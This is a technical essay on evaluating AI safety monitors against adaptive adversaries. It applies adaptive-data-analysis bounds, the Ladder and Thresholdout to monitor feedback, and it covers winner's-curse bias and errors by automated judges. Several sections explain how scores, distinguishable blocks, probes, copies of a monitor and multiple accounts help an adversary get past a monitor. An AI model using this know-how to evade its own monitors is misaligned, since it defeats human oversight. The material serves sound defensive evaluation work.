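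In 2015, Dwork and colleagues simulated the problem with random data. Each case had 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip, so no model could be right about more than half of new cases. A simulated analyst had 10,000 cases for building a model and another 10,000 as a holdout set. The analyst kept only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, chose the 500 strongest, and combined their votes to predict each label. The resulting model scored over 63% on the holdout set because it added up 500 slight, accidental correlations.

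*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) surveys how fast the largest error grows when an analyst uses a data set of n cases to ask k questions about averages, such as a model's accuracy. The last column of the table leaves out constant factors, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

| How the analyst gets answers | Growth of the largest error | k = 1,000, n = 10,000 |
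|---|---|---|
| All questions fixed in advance, exact answers | √(log k / n) | 0.03 |
| Each question chosen after earlier answers, exact answers | √(k / n) | 0.32 |
| Each question chosen after earlier answers, noise added to the answers | k^(1/4) / √n | 0.06 |
| Questions in two rounds, with a mechanism designed for few rounds | √(2 log k / n) | 0.04 |

The analyst could avoid the problem by using fresh data for every question, but splitting the data among 1,000 questions would leave only ten cases for each. Adding noise to the answers works better because it hides chance patterns in the data that a later question could exploit. According to *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026), the best safeguard depends largely on the number of rounds of adaptivity, which is the length of the longest chain of questions in which each depends on earlier answers. Noise suits long chains,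 but more specialised methods are better for short ones.

### Counting the possible answers

The 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues also proves a simple bound that holds for any kind of question. Let b be the largest chance that any one step goes wrong if the analyst chooses it before seeing the data. Suppose the analyst has received answers that fit into k bits (yes-or-no digits).

1. There are at most 2ᵏ different sets of answers that the analyst could have received.
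2. The next step depends on the data only through those answers, so there are at most 2ᵏ possible next steps.
3. Each possible step, considered alone, goes wrong with probability at most b.
4. The chance that at least one of them goes wrong is therefore at most 2ᵏb, and this also limits the risk of the step the analyst actually takes.

This is the Bonferroni argument again. The analyst appears to run one test but has in effect chosen among 2ᵏ of them, where k is the number of yes-or-no answers received. After ten answers, a risk of one in a million can rise to at most about one in a thousand.

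The risk sometimes does rise that much. Suppose someone has to guess a secret number between 1 and 1,024,000. Any fixed guess is right with probability 1/1,024,000. If ten yes-or-no answers narrow the number down to one of 1,024 equal ranges, the chance rises to 1/1,000, which is 2¹⁰ times as high.

### When the adversary sees only "pass" or "block"

The argument in the papers on adaptive data analysis also applies to monitors, although the papers do not discuss them. For an adversary, the unknown is the monitor itself, including its exact instructions, its threshold and its random variation between runs, rather than which cases ended up in the data set. A step "goes wrong" for the defender when an attempt passes, so b becomes the largest pass probability of any fixed attempt, given what the adversary does not know about the monitor.

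The maximum b covers every attack the adversary could produce, including ones the testers never thought of, whereas the miss rate p in the running example is an average over a test set. UK AISI found that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of attacks, depending on the kind. For that monitor, b would be at least 23% against an adversary who could produce the kind it missed most often.

Now suppose that the adversary sees only "pass" or "block", stops at the first pass, and follows a deterministic strategy, meaning that the same answers always lead to the same next attempt. Its first attempt, x₁, is then fixed. It makes a second attempt only if the answer to the first was "block", so its rule can produce only one second attempt, x₂. It makes a third only after two blocks, so x₃ is fixed too, and so on. The whole campaign is a list x₁, x₂, …, xₙ that the adversary could have written down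 before starting. Each item on the list passes with probability at most b. Adding these up gives

probability of at least one miss ≤ nb.

The bound also covers an adversary who makes some choices at random. Each outcome of those choices produces one fixed list, and since the bound holds for every list, it also holds on average over the lists.

If b is 0.01%, an adversary with 100 attempts therefore succeeds with probability at most 1%. The 99 verdicts before the last attempt can form only one sequence, because any pass would have ended the search. Applying the general bound without accounting for this would mean allowing for 2⁹⁹ sequences, which would make the bound useless. Dwork and colleagues count answers in the same way to analyse SparseValidate, a procedure that answers yes-or-no questions about a holdout set until a fixed number of validations have failed. Few sequences of answers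 contain so few failures, so the analyst learns little from the answers.

So an adversary who replans after every block does no better than one who plans everything in advance, because a rule such as "if ten attempts of this kind fail, try another kind" can be part of the original plan. The planned list can still be much better than a random selection of the testers' attacks, which is why the bound must use b rather than p. The bound is exact in the earlier example, where one of 100 attacks passes, so b is 1% and the chance of success within n attempts is n/100.

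An evaluator cannot measure b directly, because b is a maximum over attacks, some of which may not have been written yet. The bound is more useful for deciding which kinds of feedback a developer should restrict and a tester should vary.

### Scores, probes and copies

The nb bound depends on every earlier answer being the same. The table shows what happens when the answers can differ. In each row, b is 0.01%, and the adversary receives ten answers before making an eleventh attempt.

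| What the adversary has seen | Possible sets of ten answers | Limit on the chance that the eleventh attempt passes |
|---|---|---|
| "Block" each time | 1 | 0.01% |
| One of two distinguishable kinds of block each time | 1,024 | 10% |
| "Pass" or "block" on ten harmless probes | 1,024 | 10% |
| The same, but a third flag would have ended its access | 56 | 0.56% |
| A score from 0 to 100 each time | About 10²⁰ | None |

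A monitor might reject some attempts immediately and send others to a person, which delays the refusal. The developer may treat both as "block", but the adversary can tell them apart by the delay, so each answer reveals up to one bit of information.

A probe is a harmless message that the adversary sends only to see how the monitor reacts. The adversary keeps searching whether or not the monitor flags the probe, so the argument for a single fixed list no longer applies. Ending access after a few flags restores much of the protection, because only 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten verdicts contain two flags or fewer.

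A score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, or about 6.7 bits. Ten scores carry a little over 66 bits, so the bound exceeds 100% unless b is below about one in 10²⁰.

An adversary may still fail when the bound is above 100%, because the scores may contain nothing it can use. A combination lock illustrates how much scores can help. Suppose the lock has ten dials with ten positions each and opens at one combination. If each attempt shows only whether the lock opened, the chance of opening it within 91 attempts is about one in 110 million. But 91 attempts are always enough if each one also shows how many dials are in the right position, because the user can solve one dial at a time.

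The user of this lock needs only one round of feedback. They could try 91 settings chosen in advance, work out the right position of every dial from the results, and open the lock on the 92nd attempt. Dwork and colleagues similarly observed in 2014 that even a single round of adaptivity can mislead an analyst who receives exact answers about a data set. Delaying scores until the end of the day therefore gives little protection if the adversary can come back the next morning.

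An adversary with a copy of the monitor may not need live feedback. If the monitor is deterministic, b is 1 once the adversary finds an attack that passes the copy. If the monitor's verdicts vary between runs, b is the highest pass probability q of any attack the adversary can find.

The nb bound also covers only one campaign against a monitor whose weaknesses are still unknown. Once an adversary finds and shares an attack that reliably gets past the monitor, b is close to 1 for everyone who knows it. The developer can lower b again by changing the monitor, but only after learning of the miss.

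### What the Ladder and Thresholdout withhold

Statisticians have designed ways to answer adaptive questions without revealing too much. Two of the best known are the Ladder, which protects the public ranking in a prediction contest, and Thresholdout, which protects a holdout set.

On an ordinary leaderboard, a team sees the score of every submission. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) shows that a team can use these scores to raise its own without learning anything that would help with new cases. In a simulated contest with 1,000 test cases, a team submitted random guesses, reversed those that scored below 50%, and combined them by majority vote. Within 1,000 submissions, the combined entry scored about 80%.

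In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose showing a team a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, so the team never learns by how much an unsuccessful submission fell short. Suppose the margin is 0.01 and a team's best score is 0.70. If its next submission scores 0.704, the leaderboard still shows 0.70. If the one after that scores 0.713, the leaderboard shows 0.71, because the Ladder also rounds scores to a multiple of the margin.

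The displayed best score is guaranteed to stay close to the best true accuracy among the team's submissions, however the team chooses them. After k submissions on n test cases, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with √(k/n).

The proof relies on counting the possible answers. If each improvement has to be at least 0.1, the score can improve only about ten times, so a full history consists of when it improved and the values it reached. By the proof's formula, the history of 1,000 submissions then fits into about 183 bits. On an ordinary leaderboard that shows five decimal places, it could take about 16,600 bits.

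Honest teams seem to lose little under the Ladder. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its margin automatically to recompute the leaderboard of a Kaggle contest with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. Only a few places among the top ten changed.

The protection weakens when one person uses several accounts, because each account has its own record of improvements. Zheng extends the guarantee to M accounts and finds that the limit on the error grows with the cube root of M, so it doubles with eight accounts and is ten times as large with 1,000. These figures describe only an upper limit, but if every submission comes from a new account, the Ladder shows every score and gives no more protection than an ordinary leaderboard.

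Blum and Hardt also describe a version that keeps one record for each place in the ranking instead of one for each team, so a team gains nothing by opening more accounts. A developer who limits feedback from a monitor can likewise apply the limit to each account separately or across accounts.

Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in the 2015 paper, gives the analyst full access to the training data and answers questions about the holdout set. A question might ask for the accuracy of a particular model. The procedure compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the holdout set:

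- If the two are close, it returns the training answer. The analyst already has that figure and learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees.
- If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Random noise in the threshold also prevents the analyst from learning exactly how close a comparison was. With high probability, every answer stays within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The total number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided the number of questions that expose overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. The proof uses differential privacy, which limits how much any single case in the data can affect the probabilities of the answers.

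In the simulation with meaningless labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, although the accuracy it reported could be off by up to four percentage points. Dwork and colleagues used a lower threshold and less noise there than their proof requires, so the simulation does not show how Thresholdout would perform at settings where the guarantee holds.

### Which guarantees carry over to monitors

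The 2ᵏb bound holds for a monitor as well as a data set, because it does not depend on what the answers are used for. But it is much less useful for a monitor, because b is much larger. In a contest with 10,000 test cases, b is the chance that a submission chosen in advance gets a score more than ten percentage points wrong. That chance is less than one in 10⁸⁶, because errors on individual cases average out. Multiplying it by 2¹⁸³, for the 183 bits that the Ladder reveals, still leaves it below one in 10³⁰.

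A monitor's verdict on one attack is not based on such an average. If b is 1%, the bound reaches 100% after fewer than seven bits are disclosed, so a single score from 0 to 100 is enough to reach it. Even if b is 0.01%, two scores are enough.

The main guarantees of the Ladder and Thresholdout do not solve this problem, because they protect the accuracy of reported scores. A contest organiser welcomes better models as long as the displayed accuracy is true, but a developer does not want the adversary to find better attacks, whether they exploit a general weakness or an accident of this particular monitor. An attack that works only because of such an accident is "overfitted" in the statistical sense, but it still gets past the monitor the adversary faces.

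The practice of giving few, coarse answers carries over. A developer can use the same message for every block, keep scores out of any log the adversary can read, and combine the feedback that several accounts receive. This makes the monitor harder for honest users to work with, since a person or agent whose harmless action was blocked may need to know why to correct it.

Adding noise is less useful here than in data analysis. Noise makes a disclosed score less informative, but enough noise to protect the monitor may also make the score useless to honest users. Noise in the verdict itself would cause more misses and false positives.

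Another approach measures the information that the answers reveal on average. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, consider an analyst who looks at many noisy results and reports one of them. They prove that

average exaggeration of the reported result ≤ σ√(2I).

Here σ is the typical size of the noise in one result. I is the mutual information between the results and the choice of which one to report, and it measures how strongly the choice depends on the noise. If the analyst chooses independently of the noise, I is zero and there is no exaggeration on average. If the analyst picks the best of 100 results, I is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, and the average exaggeration is at most about 3σ.

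This result applies to an adversary that searches for low suspicion scores. Suppose each attack's score varies from run to run along a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, and the adversary runs 100 attacks once each and picks the one with the lowest score. On average, that score will be at most about 15 points below the attack's own mean, so the attack may score higher when the adversary uses it again. Evaluators who select a result this way also mislead themselves, a problem the next section covers.

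Russo and Zou also show that the information adds up over successive questions, so an analyst can keep a running total and stop at a limit. However, their bound limits an average error, while a defender using a monitor needs to limit the chance of a rare event.

Suppose a monitor has a secret setting with 2²⁰, or about a million, possible values, and anyone who guesses the setting can get past it. An error message reveals the setting one time in 20 and nothing otherwise. This raises the adversary's chance of getting past the monitor from about one in a million to at least 5%. But the message reveals only one bit on average (20 bits × 1/20), and using that average as k in the 2ᵏb bound would wrongly put the chance at about two in a million.

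Smith shows that if the answers reveal k bits on average, the chance is at most (k + 1)/log₂(1/b), which in this example is 2/20, or 10%. An evaluator who wants the stronger 2ᵏb bound has to count every answer the adversary could receive, including unusual ones such as a detailed crash report.

### Designing the test

Computer scientists have already defined error rates for a yes-or-no filter facing an adaptive adversary. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set, such as a list of banned addresses. It always reports members of the set as present, but occasionally reports a non-member as present too. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) defines the filter's error rate against an adversary who chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. The guarantee holds for a stated number of queries, t, and the paper shows how much extra memory the filter needs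 as t grows. *Bloom Filters, Adaptivity, and the Dictionary Problem* (2017) also specifies that the adversary sees only "present" or "absent", and allows the filter to correct its errors as they are discovered.

Before testing a monitor, the evaluator can specify what the adversary knows, what it sees after each attempt, how many attempts and accounts it has, and whether the developer may change the monitor during a campaign. The adversary may know only that a monitor exists, have a general description or a similar monitor to rehearse against, or have an exact copy. The table lists the levels of feedback for an adversary without a copy.

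| Feedback | What the adversary sees | Limit on the chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing until the campaign is over | nb |
| Verdicts | "Pass" or a single uniform "block", with the search ending at the first pass | nb |
| Verdicts and probes | Also the verdicts on harmless messages | Grows with the number of possible sets of answers |
| Scores | The suspicion score of each attempt | Usually none |
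| Explanations | The monitor's reasons in words | Usually none |

The evaluator then counts each campaign as one trial, as in the section on estimation. All the accounts an adversary uses for one goal belong to the same campaign. Otherwise, if the adversary split the work among ten accounts, the evaluator would count one success as one success and nine failures.

Evaluators should report results separately for each level. In an invented example, testers with a general description of a monitor get past it in 4 of 100 campaigns when they see only verdicts, in 22 when they also see scores, and in 71 when they can rehearse on a copy. The combined success rate of 32% would not describe any of these adversaries, and it would change if the evaluator ran more campaigns at one level than another.

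An adversary can always ignore extra information, so the best possible adversary at one level does at least as well as the best at any level with less information. An evaluator who can test only one level should therefore choose the one that gives the adversary the most information it could realistically get. If testers succeed less often with the monitor's scores than without them, by more than chance would explain, they are probably using the scores badly and the result understates the risk. This comparison is fair only if testers are allowed the same number of attempts and have comparable goals at each level.

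The evaluator also needs a rule for learning between campaigns. A team that discovers a weakness in its first campaign will use it in the second, so the two results are not independent. The evaluator could assign a new team to every campaign, or erase an automated attacker's memory between campaigns, but this would exclude adversaries who prepare for weeks.

Alternatively, evaluators can let the attacker practise on one set of goals, then freeze its methods and count only campaigns at new goals. The attacker may still respond to the monitor's answers within each campaign. The result then describes an adversary with that much preparation. Testing several attackers, each prepared separately, would show how much the result depends on one team's ideas.

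Preparation can greatly increase an attack's success rate. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests by NIST, the US standards agency, in which attacks newly developed for a 2024 model succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used to develop them, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

If the monitor's protection relies on a secret, the evaluator has to test that secret too. Suppose a developer picks the monitor's instructions at random from 1,000 versions, and each attack gets past at most ten of them. Then b is at most 1% for an adversary who does not know which version is in use. To estimate the risk from this adversary, the evaluator should draw a new version for each campaign. If every campaign uses the same version, the results show how secure that version is but little about the other 999. But if the developer will use a single version for a year,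 many adversaries will face it, and a weakness that any of them finds and shares will remain until the developer replaces that version.

Evaluators who rehearse attacks on a stand-in monitor should include the strongest one that a real adversary could plausibly obtain, and name it beside the result. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, in a public competition with more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. If monitors behave similarly, testers who rehearse only on a weak stand-in will underestimate an adversary who has access to a strong one.

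## Selection and error on the evaluator's side

Developers try many prompts, models and thresholds before they publish a detection rate, and red teams try many attacks. Both tend to report their best result, and the best of many noisy results usually looks better than it is. A developer's search therefore makes the published detection rate too high, while a red team's makes it too low. The judge of each attack's success also makes errors, and some of these accumulate over repeated attempts.

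The table gives the direction and size of each bias in the examples worked out below.

| Practice | True detection rate | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports the best of 20 equal monitors | 90% | 95.2% |
| The developer lowers the threshold until the monitor catches all 100 test attacks | 99% | 100% |
| The evaluator looks for faults only in attacks that the monitor missed | 90% | 94.7% |
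| The red team reports the best of 20 equal attack styles | 90% | 84.1% |
| The evaluator counts harmless attempts that passed as misses | 99% | 94.1% |
| The judge overlooks a fifth of the real misses | 99% | 99.2% |

### The best of twenty monitors

Suppose a developer builds 20 monitors, each of which truly catches 90% of attacks, and tests each one on 100 independently drawn attacks. Chance gives each monitor's score a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The 20 scores will average about 90%, but the highest will be about 95.2% on average (95.6% using the common bell-curve approximation).

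A developer who publishes the highest score makes the monitor's miss rate look half as large as it is. A reader would then estimate a 39% chance of at least one miss in ten independent attempts, when the actual chance is 65%.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, explain that the bias is largest when many competitors are close. In the example, the monitors are equally good, so the winner's lead is pure luck. If one monitor were far better than the rest, it would nearly always win, and its score would hardly be inflated. Testing all the monitors on the same 100 attacks also reduces the bias, because an easy set raises every score. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the winner's expected excess falls from about five or six points to about four.

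An ordinary confidence interval does not correct the bias. If a monitor catches 96 of 100 attacks, the standard exact 95% interval runs from 90.1% to 98.9%, which excludes the true rate of 90%. One monitor chosen in advance has a 2.4% chance of scoring that well, but the chance that at least one of 20 does is 1 − (1 − 0.024)²⁰, or about 38%.

Tests without any misses have the same problem. A monitor that misses 4% of attacks has a 1.7% chance of catching all 100 attacks in a test, but if 20 such monitors are tested, there is a 29% chance that at least one of them does. The rule of three would then put that monitor's miss rate at no more than 3%, when it is actually 4%.

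*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots based on users' votes. A few companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To measure the effect of luck alone, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was well within the margins of error, but a company could have published the higher score and moved up several places. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking, and they disclosed this.

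Choosing the threshold using the test attacks can also inflate the reported detection rate. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the lowest score among 100 test attacks, so that the monitor catches them all, and reports a detection rate of 100%. A new attack from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 101 scores, so it has a 1/101 chance of scoring lowest and getting past the monitor. The true detection rate is therefore about 99% on average.

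Suppose an evaluator sets a monitor's threshold at the lowest score among 100 test attacks, so that the monitor catches all of them. If an adversary then makes 100 new attempts from the same source, the chance of at least one miss is exactly 50%, assuming no ties. The adversary succeeds if the lowest of all 200 scores belongs to one of its attempts rather than a test attack, and the two are equally likely.

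### The best of twenty attacks

Red teams make the opposite error. Suppose a red team has 20 styles of attack, each of which truly gets past the monitor on 10% of goals, and tries each style on 100 separately drawn goals. On average, the most successful style will appear to work on 15.9% of goals. If the red team reports that figure, readers will conclude that the monitor catches only 84.1% of these attacks, when it really catches 90%.

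A real adversary would also choose its best attack, so the red team is right to search for one. But reporting the success rate from the goals used to choose the attack is a mistake, because part of that success is luck that will not carry over to new goals.

Testing the winning style on new goals gives an unbiased estimate of how well that style works, but a larger search might still find a better style.

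### Bias without deliberate searching

An evaluator can introduce the same bias while running only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish this from deliberate p-hacking. In the case they describe, the researcher runs one reasonable test but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently. The researcher can truthfully deny p-hacking, but the p-value is still misleading because its calculation assumes the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data.

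One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a psychology paper about men's arm circumference, social status and views on redistributing wealth. The pattern it reported was not significant in the American sample until the researchers dropped two survey questions that agreed poorly with the others. Gelman and Loken accept that such decisions may make perfect sense, but the problem is that the decisions depended on the data.

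Evaluating a monitor involves many similar choices. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 test attacks, and the evaluator reads only the ten it missed to find out why. Five seem unrealistic, so the evaluator removes them and reports 90 out of 95, or 94.7%. Each removal may be justified. But if half of the 90 detected attacks were equally unrealistic, removing those too would leave 45 detections out of 50, or 90% again. The evaluator made only one calculation but still inflated the result almost as much as choosing the best of 20 monitors would.

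*Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), a blog post by Gelman, adds that choices about cleaning data are as much a source of bias as choices about analysing it. For monitors, the cleaning choices include whether to count an attempt that crashed and whether to treat two similar attacks as duplicates. An evaluator can avoid the bias by making these choices before seeing the monitor's verdicts.

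### Splitting the data

The simplest remedy is for the developer to choose the monitor using one set of attacks and measure its detection rate on a separate holdout set. The holdout rate is then unbiased, no matter how the developer searched for the monitor.

Using separate attacks to choose a monitor and to score it leaves less data for each step. If the developer splits 100 attacks in half, the standard deviation of the final score rises from 3 percentage points to 4.2 for a monitor that catches 90% of attacks. The developer is also less likely to choose the better monitor. Suppose one monitor catches 90% of attacks and another catches 95%, and the developer tests each on its own sample. The chance of choosing the better one is about 91% with 100 attacks per monitor and about 83% with 50.

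The attacks should be split by goal. If attacks on one goal appear in both sets, a monitor chosen because it happened to handle that goal well will probably do well on it again, so some of the bias will remain. Evaluators who can write new goals after choosing the monitor don't have to hold back any of the original data, but they have to run new tests.

### Correcting for the selection

Another approach, conditional inference, uses all the data for both steps and adjusts the confidence interval. The adjustment is based on how the winning monitor's score would vary across only those repetitions of the test in which that monitor won. Because a monitor can win only by scoring above its closest competitor, the method assigns zero probability to scores below the runner-up's.

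A winning monitor's score is weaker evidence of its true detection rate when the runner-up scored almost as high. Suppose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of three points, and the winner scored 96%. Without any correction, the 95% interval starts at about 90%. Conditioning on the winner having beaten the runner-up moves the start to about 89% if the runner-up scored 90%, and to about 63% if the runner-up scored 95%. The second interval is much wider because, once we know the winner scored at least 95%, a score of 96% is not surprising even for a much weaker monitor.

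*Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares corrections for randomised experiments, reports that conditional intervals can become infinitely long when the leading candidates are close. It describes a hybrid method that prevents this by combining the conditional interval with a wider one that covers all the candidates. However, according to *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024), the hybrid gives up the guarantee for each particular winner and is valid only on average over all the possible winners.

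That distinction matters when someone has to rely on one monitor. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, illustrate it with a clinical trial. A claim about drug A, made because drug A won, needs a guarantee that holds among the trials that drug A wins, whereas a claim about whichever treatment wins may need only the average guarantee. A company about to deploy a particular monitor needs the first kind of guarantee.

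Bakshi and colleagues shorten the intervals by choosing the winner partly at random. Candidates with higher scores have better odds, and the evaluator knows those odds and can use them to calculate the correction. In one of their simulations, the standard conditional intervals were about six times as long as theirs. The draw sometimes picks a monitor that did not have the top score, but the evaluator can limit the expected loss.

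With simultaneous intervals, the evaluator doesn't need to know how the developer chose a candidate. The evaluator makes the intervals wide enough to cover the true rates of all the candidates at once with 95% confidence, so the chosen candidate's interval is also valid. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, developed this approach for regression, where researchers often choose variables after looking at the data. Their intervals remain valid whether the researchers followed a formal rule or a hunch.

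The simplest version is the Bonferroni correction. For one monitor that catches 90 of 100 attacks, the 95% interval extends about 5.9 points either side of the score, and for 20 monitors it extends about 9.1 points. The width grows slowly. Ten yes-or-no design choices produce 1,024 possible monitors, but the interval is only about twice as wide as for one. Berk and colleagues show that in the regression problem, which allows far more combinations, the width grows at a rate between √(log p) and √p, where p is the number of variables.

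The correction also requires a manageable number of extra tests when the winning monitor has no misses. With 20 candidates, Bonferroni replaces the 5% error level with 0.05/20, or 0.25%. Because 0.25% is 5% squared, supporting the same upper limit on the miss rate takes exactly twice as many tests without a miss. Each candidate therefore needs 200 such tests to support the limit that a single monitor could support with 100.

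The Bonferroni correction adjusts equally for every candidate, including those that never had a realistic chance of winning. Zrnic and Fithian's method adjusts mainly for the close competitors, and its interval approaches the ordinary confidence interval when the winner is far ahead. As with p-hacking, any such correction is too small if the developer tried 200 prompts and disclosed only 20.

### Registering a plan in advance

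Evaluators can also prevent the problem by recording their choices before they see any results. A plan for a monitor evaluation would fix the monitor's version and threshold, the goals, the attempt budget, the judge and the rules for excluding attempts. The red team can still search however it likes within that budget, as long as the plan specifies how the evaluator will measure the result.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". The study compared the measured safety of models in different software setups and found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it.

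Some newer proposals address tests run before the plan exists. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) includes questions about how many prompts researchers explored and which models they tried during development. According to the template, testing fifteen prompts is not necessarily misconduct, but readers need to know about it because the registered prompt may be the one that happened to give the expected result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, covers whether a public, timestamped plan existed before anyone built the evaluation.

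A preregistration's timestamp proves little if a developer can run an automated test in an hour, see the result and then register the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) prevents this by committing to test models that do not exist yet. After trying 11 configurations on 14 existing models, the study registered its full protocol on March 25, 2026, and applied it to six models released later. An evaluator could likewise register a protocol for the next version of a monitor.

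Preregistration reduces flexibility, because an evaluator whose plan contains a mistake has to follow it anyway or report a departure from it. Gelman writes in the 2018 post that performing one preregistered comparison is not his preferred solution. *Safety Under Scaffolding* describes an alternative called specification curve analysis, in which researchers list the plausible ways to analyse the data and show how the result changes under each. Evaluators could report a monitor's detection rate under every reasonable exclusion rule, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on one of them.

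### How judge errors accumulate

None of these remedies helps if the judge is wrong about which attacks succeeded. Suppose an adversary makes 100 attempts, all harmless, and the monitor correctly lets them pass. If the judge calls 1% of harmless attempts harmful, independently each time, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success, by the same formula as for a monitor's misses.

The opposite error, overlooking a real success, matters less with repeated attempts. Suppose five real attacks get past the monitor, and the judge overlooks each with probability 20%, again independently. The chance that it overlooks all five is 0.03%. When one success is enough, repeated attempts produce more false alarms from the judge but also give it several chances to notice a real success. If only one real attack gets past the monitor, the judge has one chance to notice it, and missing it makes the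 monitor look better than it is.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter. They sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. When they drew one answer per request, none of three automated judges counted any successes. They then drew 100 answers per request and counted a request as a success if the judging procedure accepted any of its answers.

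| Judge | Requests with a reported success in 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching, which accepts any answer without a listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| A trained classifier | 80% |
| A language model with stricter written criteria | 50% |
| An informal check by hand | About 42% |

Some of the answers were incoherent text that contained words from the request. Keyword matching accepts such text because it contains no refusal. Judge error explains only part of the increase from repetition, however, since the informal hand check still found success on about 42% of requests. That check relied on one person's judgement, and Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment only once, so the gap between 42% and 50% may not mean much.

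Judges can also distort comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for one attempt per goal:

expected reported success = (true positive rate × a) + (false positive rate × (1 − a)),

where a is the true success rate. The true positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate is the share of failures that it calls successes. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. It nevertheless reports success rates of 46% and 60%, because it more often overlooks successes against the first system and more often invents them against the second.

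An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the formula for a, but this works poorly when real successes are rare. If the judge reports success on 1.2% of attempts and its false positive rate is somewhere between 0.8% and 1.2%, the true success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.4%. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one miss could then be anywhere from zero to about 33%.

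### Why judges do worse on selected attempts

A judge's accuracy on ordinary cases may not apply to the cases a search selects. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 model outputs that one automated judge had called harmful, then tested four other judges on them. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the four were right only slightly more often than a coin flip. These outputs were unusually difficult because the first judge had removed the ones it considered safe. The figure therefore describes accuracy on the kind of case that decides a best-of-n result, not the accuracy of judges in general.

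Correcting for false alarms also changed the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, a best-of-n attack fell from the highest reported success rate to the lowest after the correction. That attack could make up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave the judge many chances to make a mistake.

The study recommends collecting several apparent successes per goal instead of stopping at the first. If each has a 30% chance of being real, independently of the others, five give an 83% chance that at least one is real. This helps less if the judge misunderstands the goal and makes the same mistake each time. Adding more judges doesn't reliably fix this, because on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong.

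The search should also not use the final judge to choose its attempts, because it will favour attempts that exploit the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues found that choosing responses with a separate scoring model lowered the measured success rate only modestly. However, the scorer and the judge were trained in the same way on similar data, so they may have shared many errors.

### Attacks that have become harmless

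Searching for attacks that a monitor will let through tends to produce attempts that are no longer attacks. Suppose an agent is trying to copy a customer database and makes each attempt less conspicuous than the last. Eventually one attempt copies an empty table, and the monitor correctly lets it through. Counting this as a miss would penalise the monitor for being correct and favour one that flags everything.

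A small share of harmless attempts can account for most of the attempts that get past a monitor. Suppose 5% of attempts have become harmless, and the monitor misses 1% of the real attacks and passes 99% of the harmless attempts. Out of 10,000 attempts, 95 real attacks and 495 harmless attempts get through, so only 16% of the attempts that pass are real attacks. An evaluator who counts every pass as a miss will report a miss rate of 5.9% instead of 1%.

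Where possible, the evaluator should run the attempt in an isolated test environment and check whether the harm occurs, for example whether customer records reach the outside server. This relies less on the judge's opinion. The evaluator should check flagged attempts, or a random sample of them, in the same way. Otherwise the evaluator will exclude harmless attempts that the monitor did not flag but count those it flagged as detections.

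### Checking the winners

The first check is to have people re-judge the selected passes without knowing which monitor produced them or what the automated judge decided. The reviewers should also see some flagged attempts and some known harmless ones, so that they don't assume every case is a success. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) recommends screening by hand particularly for attacks that use many attempts, and notes that human judges can also make false positive errors.

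The work is manageable because reviewers don't have to read most attempts. With 100 goals and 100 harmless attempts at each, a judge with a 1% false positive rate will wrongly report about 100 successes, spread over about 63 goals. Reviewers have to read those 100 cases instead of all 10,000. They should also sample the attempts that the judge called harmless, since any attacks it missed will be in that group.

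The second check measures the judge's errors over the whole selection procedure, as Nguyen and colleagues advise. The evaluator can run campaigns that contain only harmless attempts, written in the same style as the real attacks, and count how many the procedure reports as successful. If it reports no successes in 59 campaigns, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the false success rate per campaign is at most 5%. A judge with an independent 1% error rate on each attempt would fail this check, producing about 37 false successes in 59 campaigns of 100 attempts.

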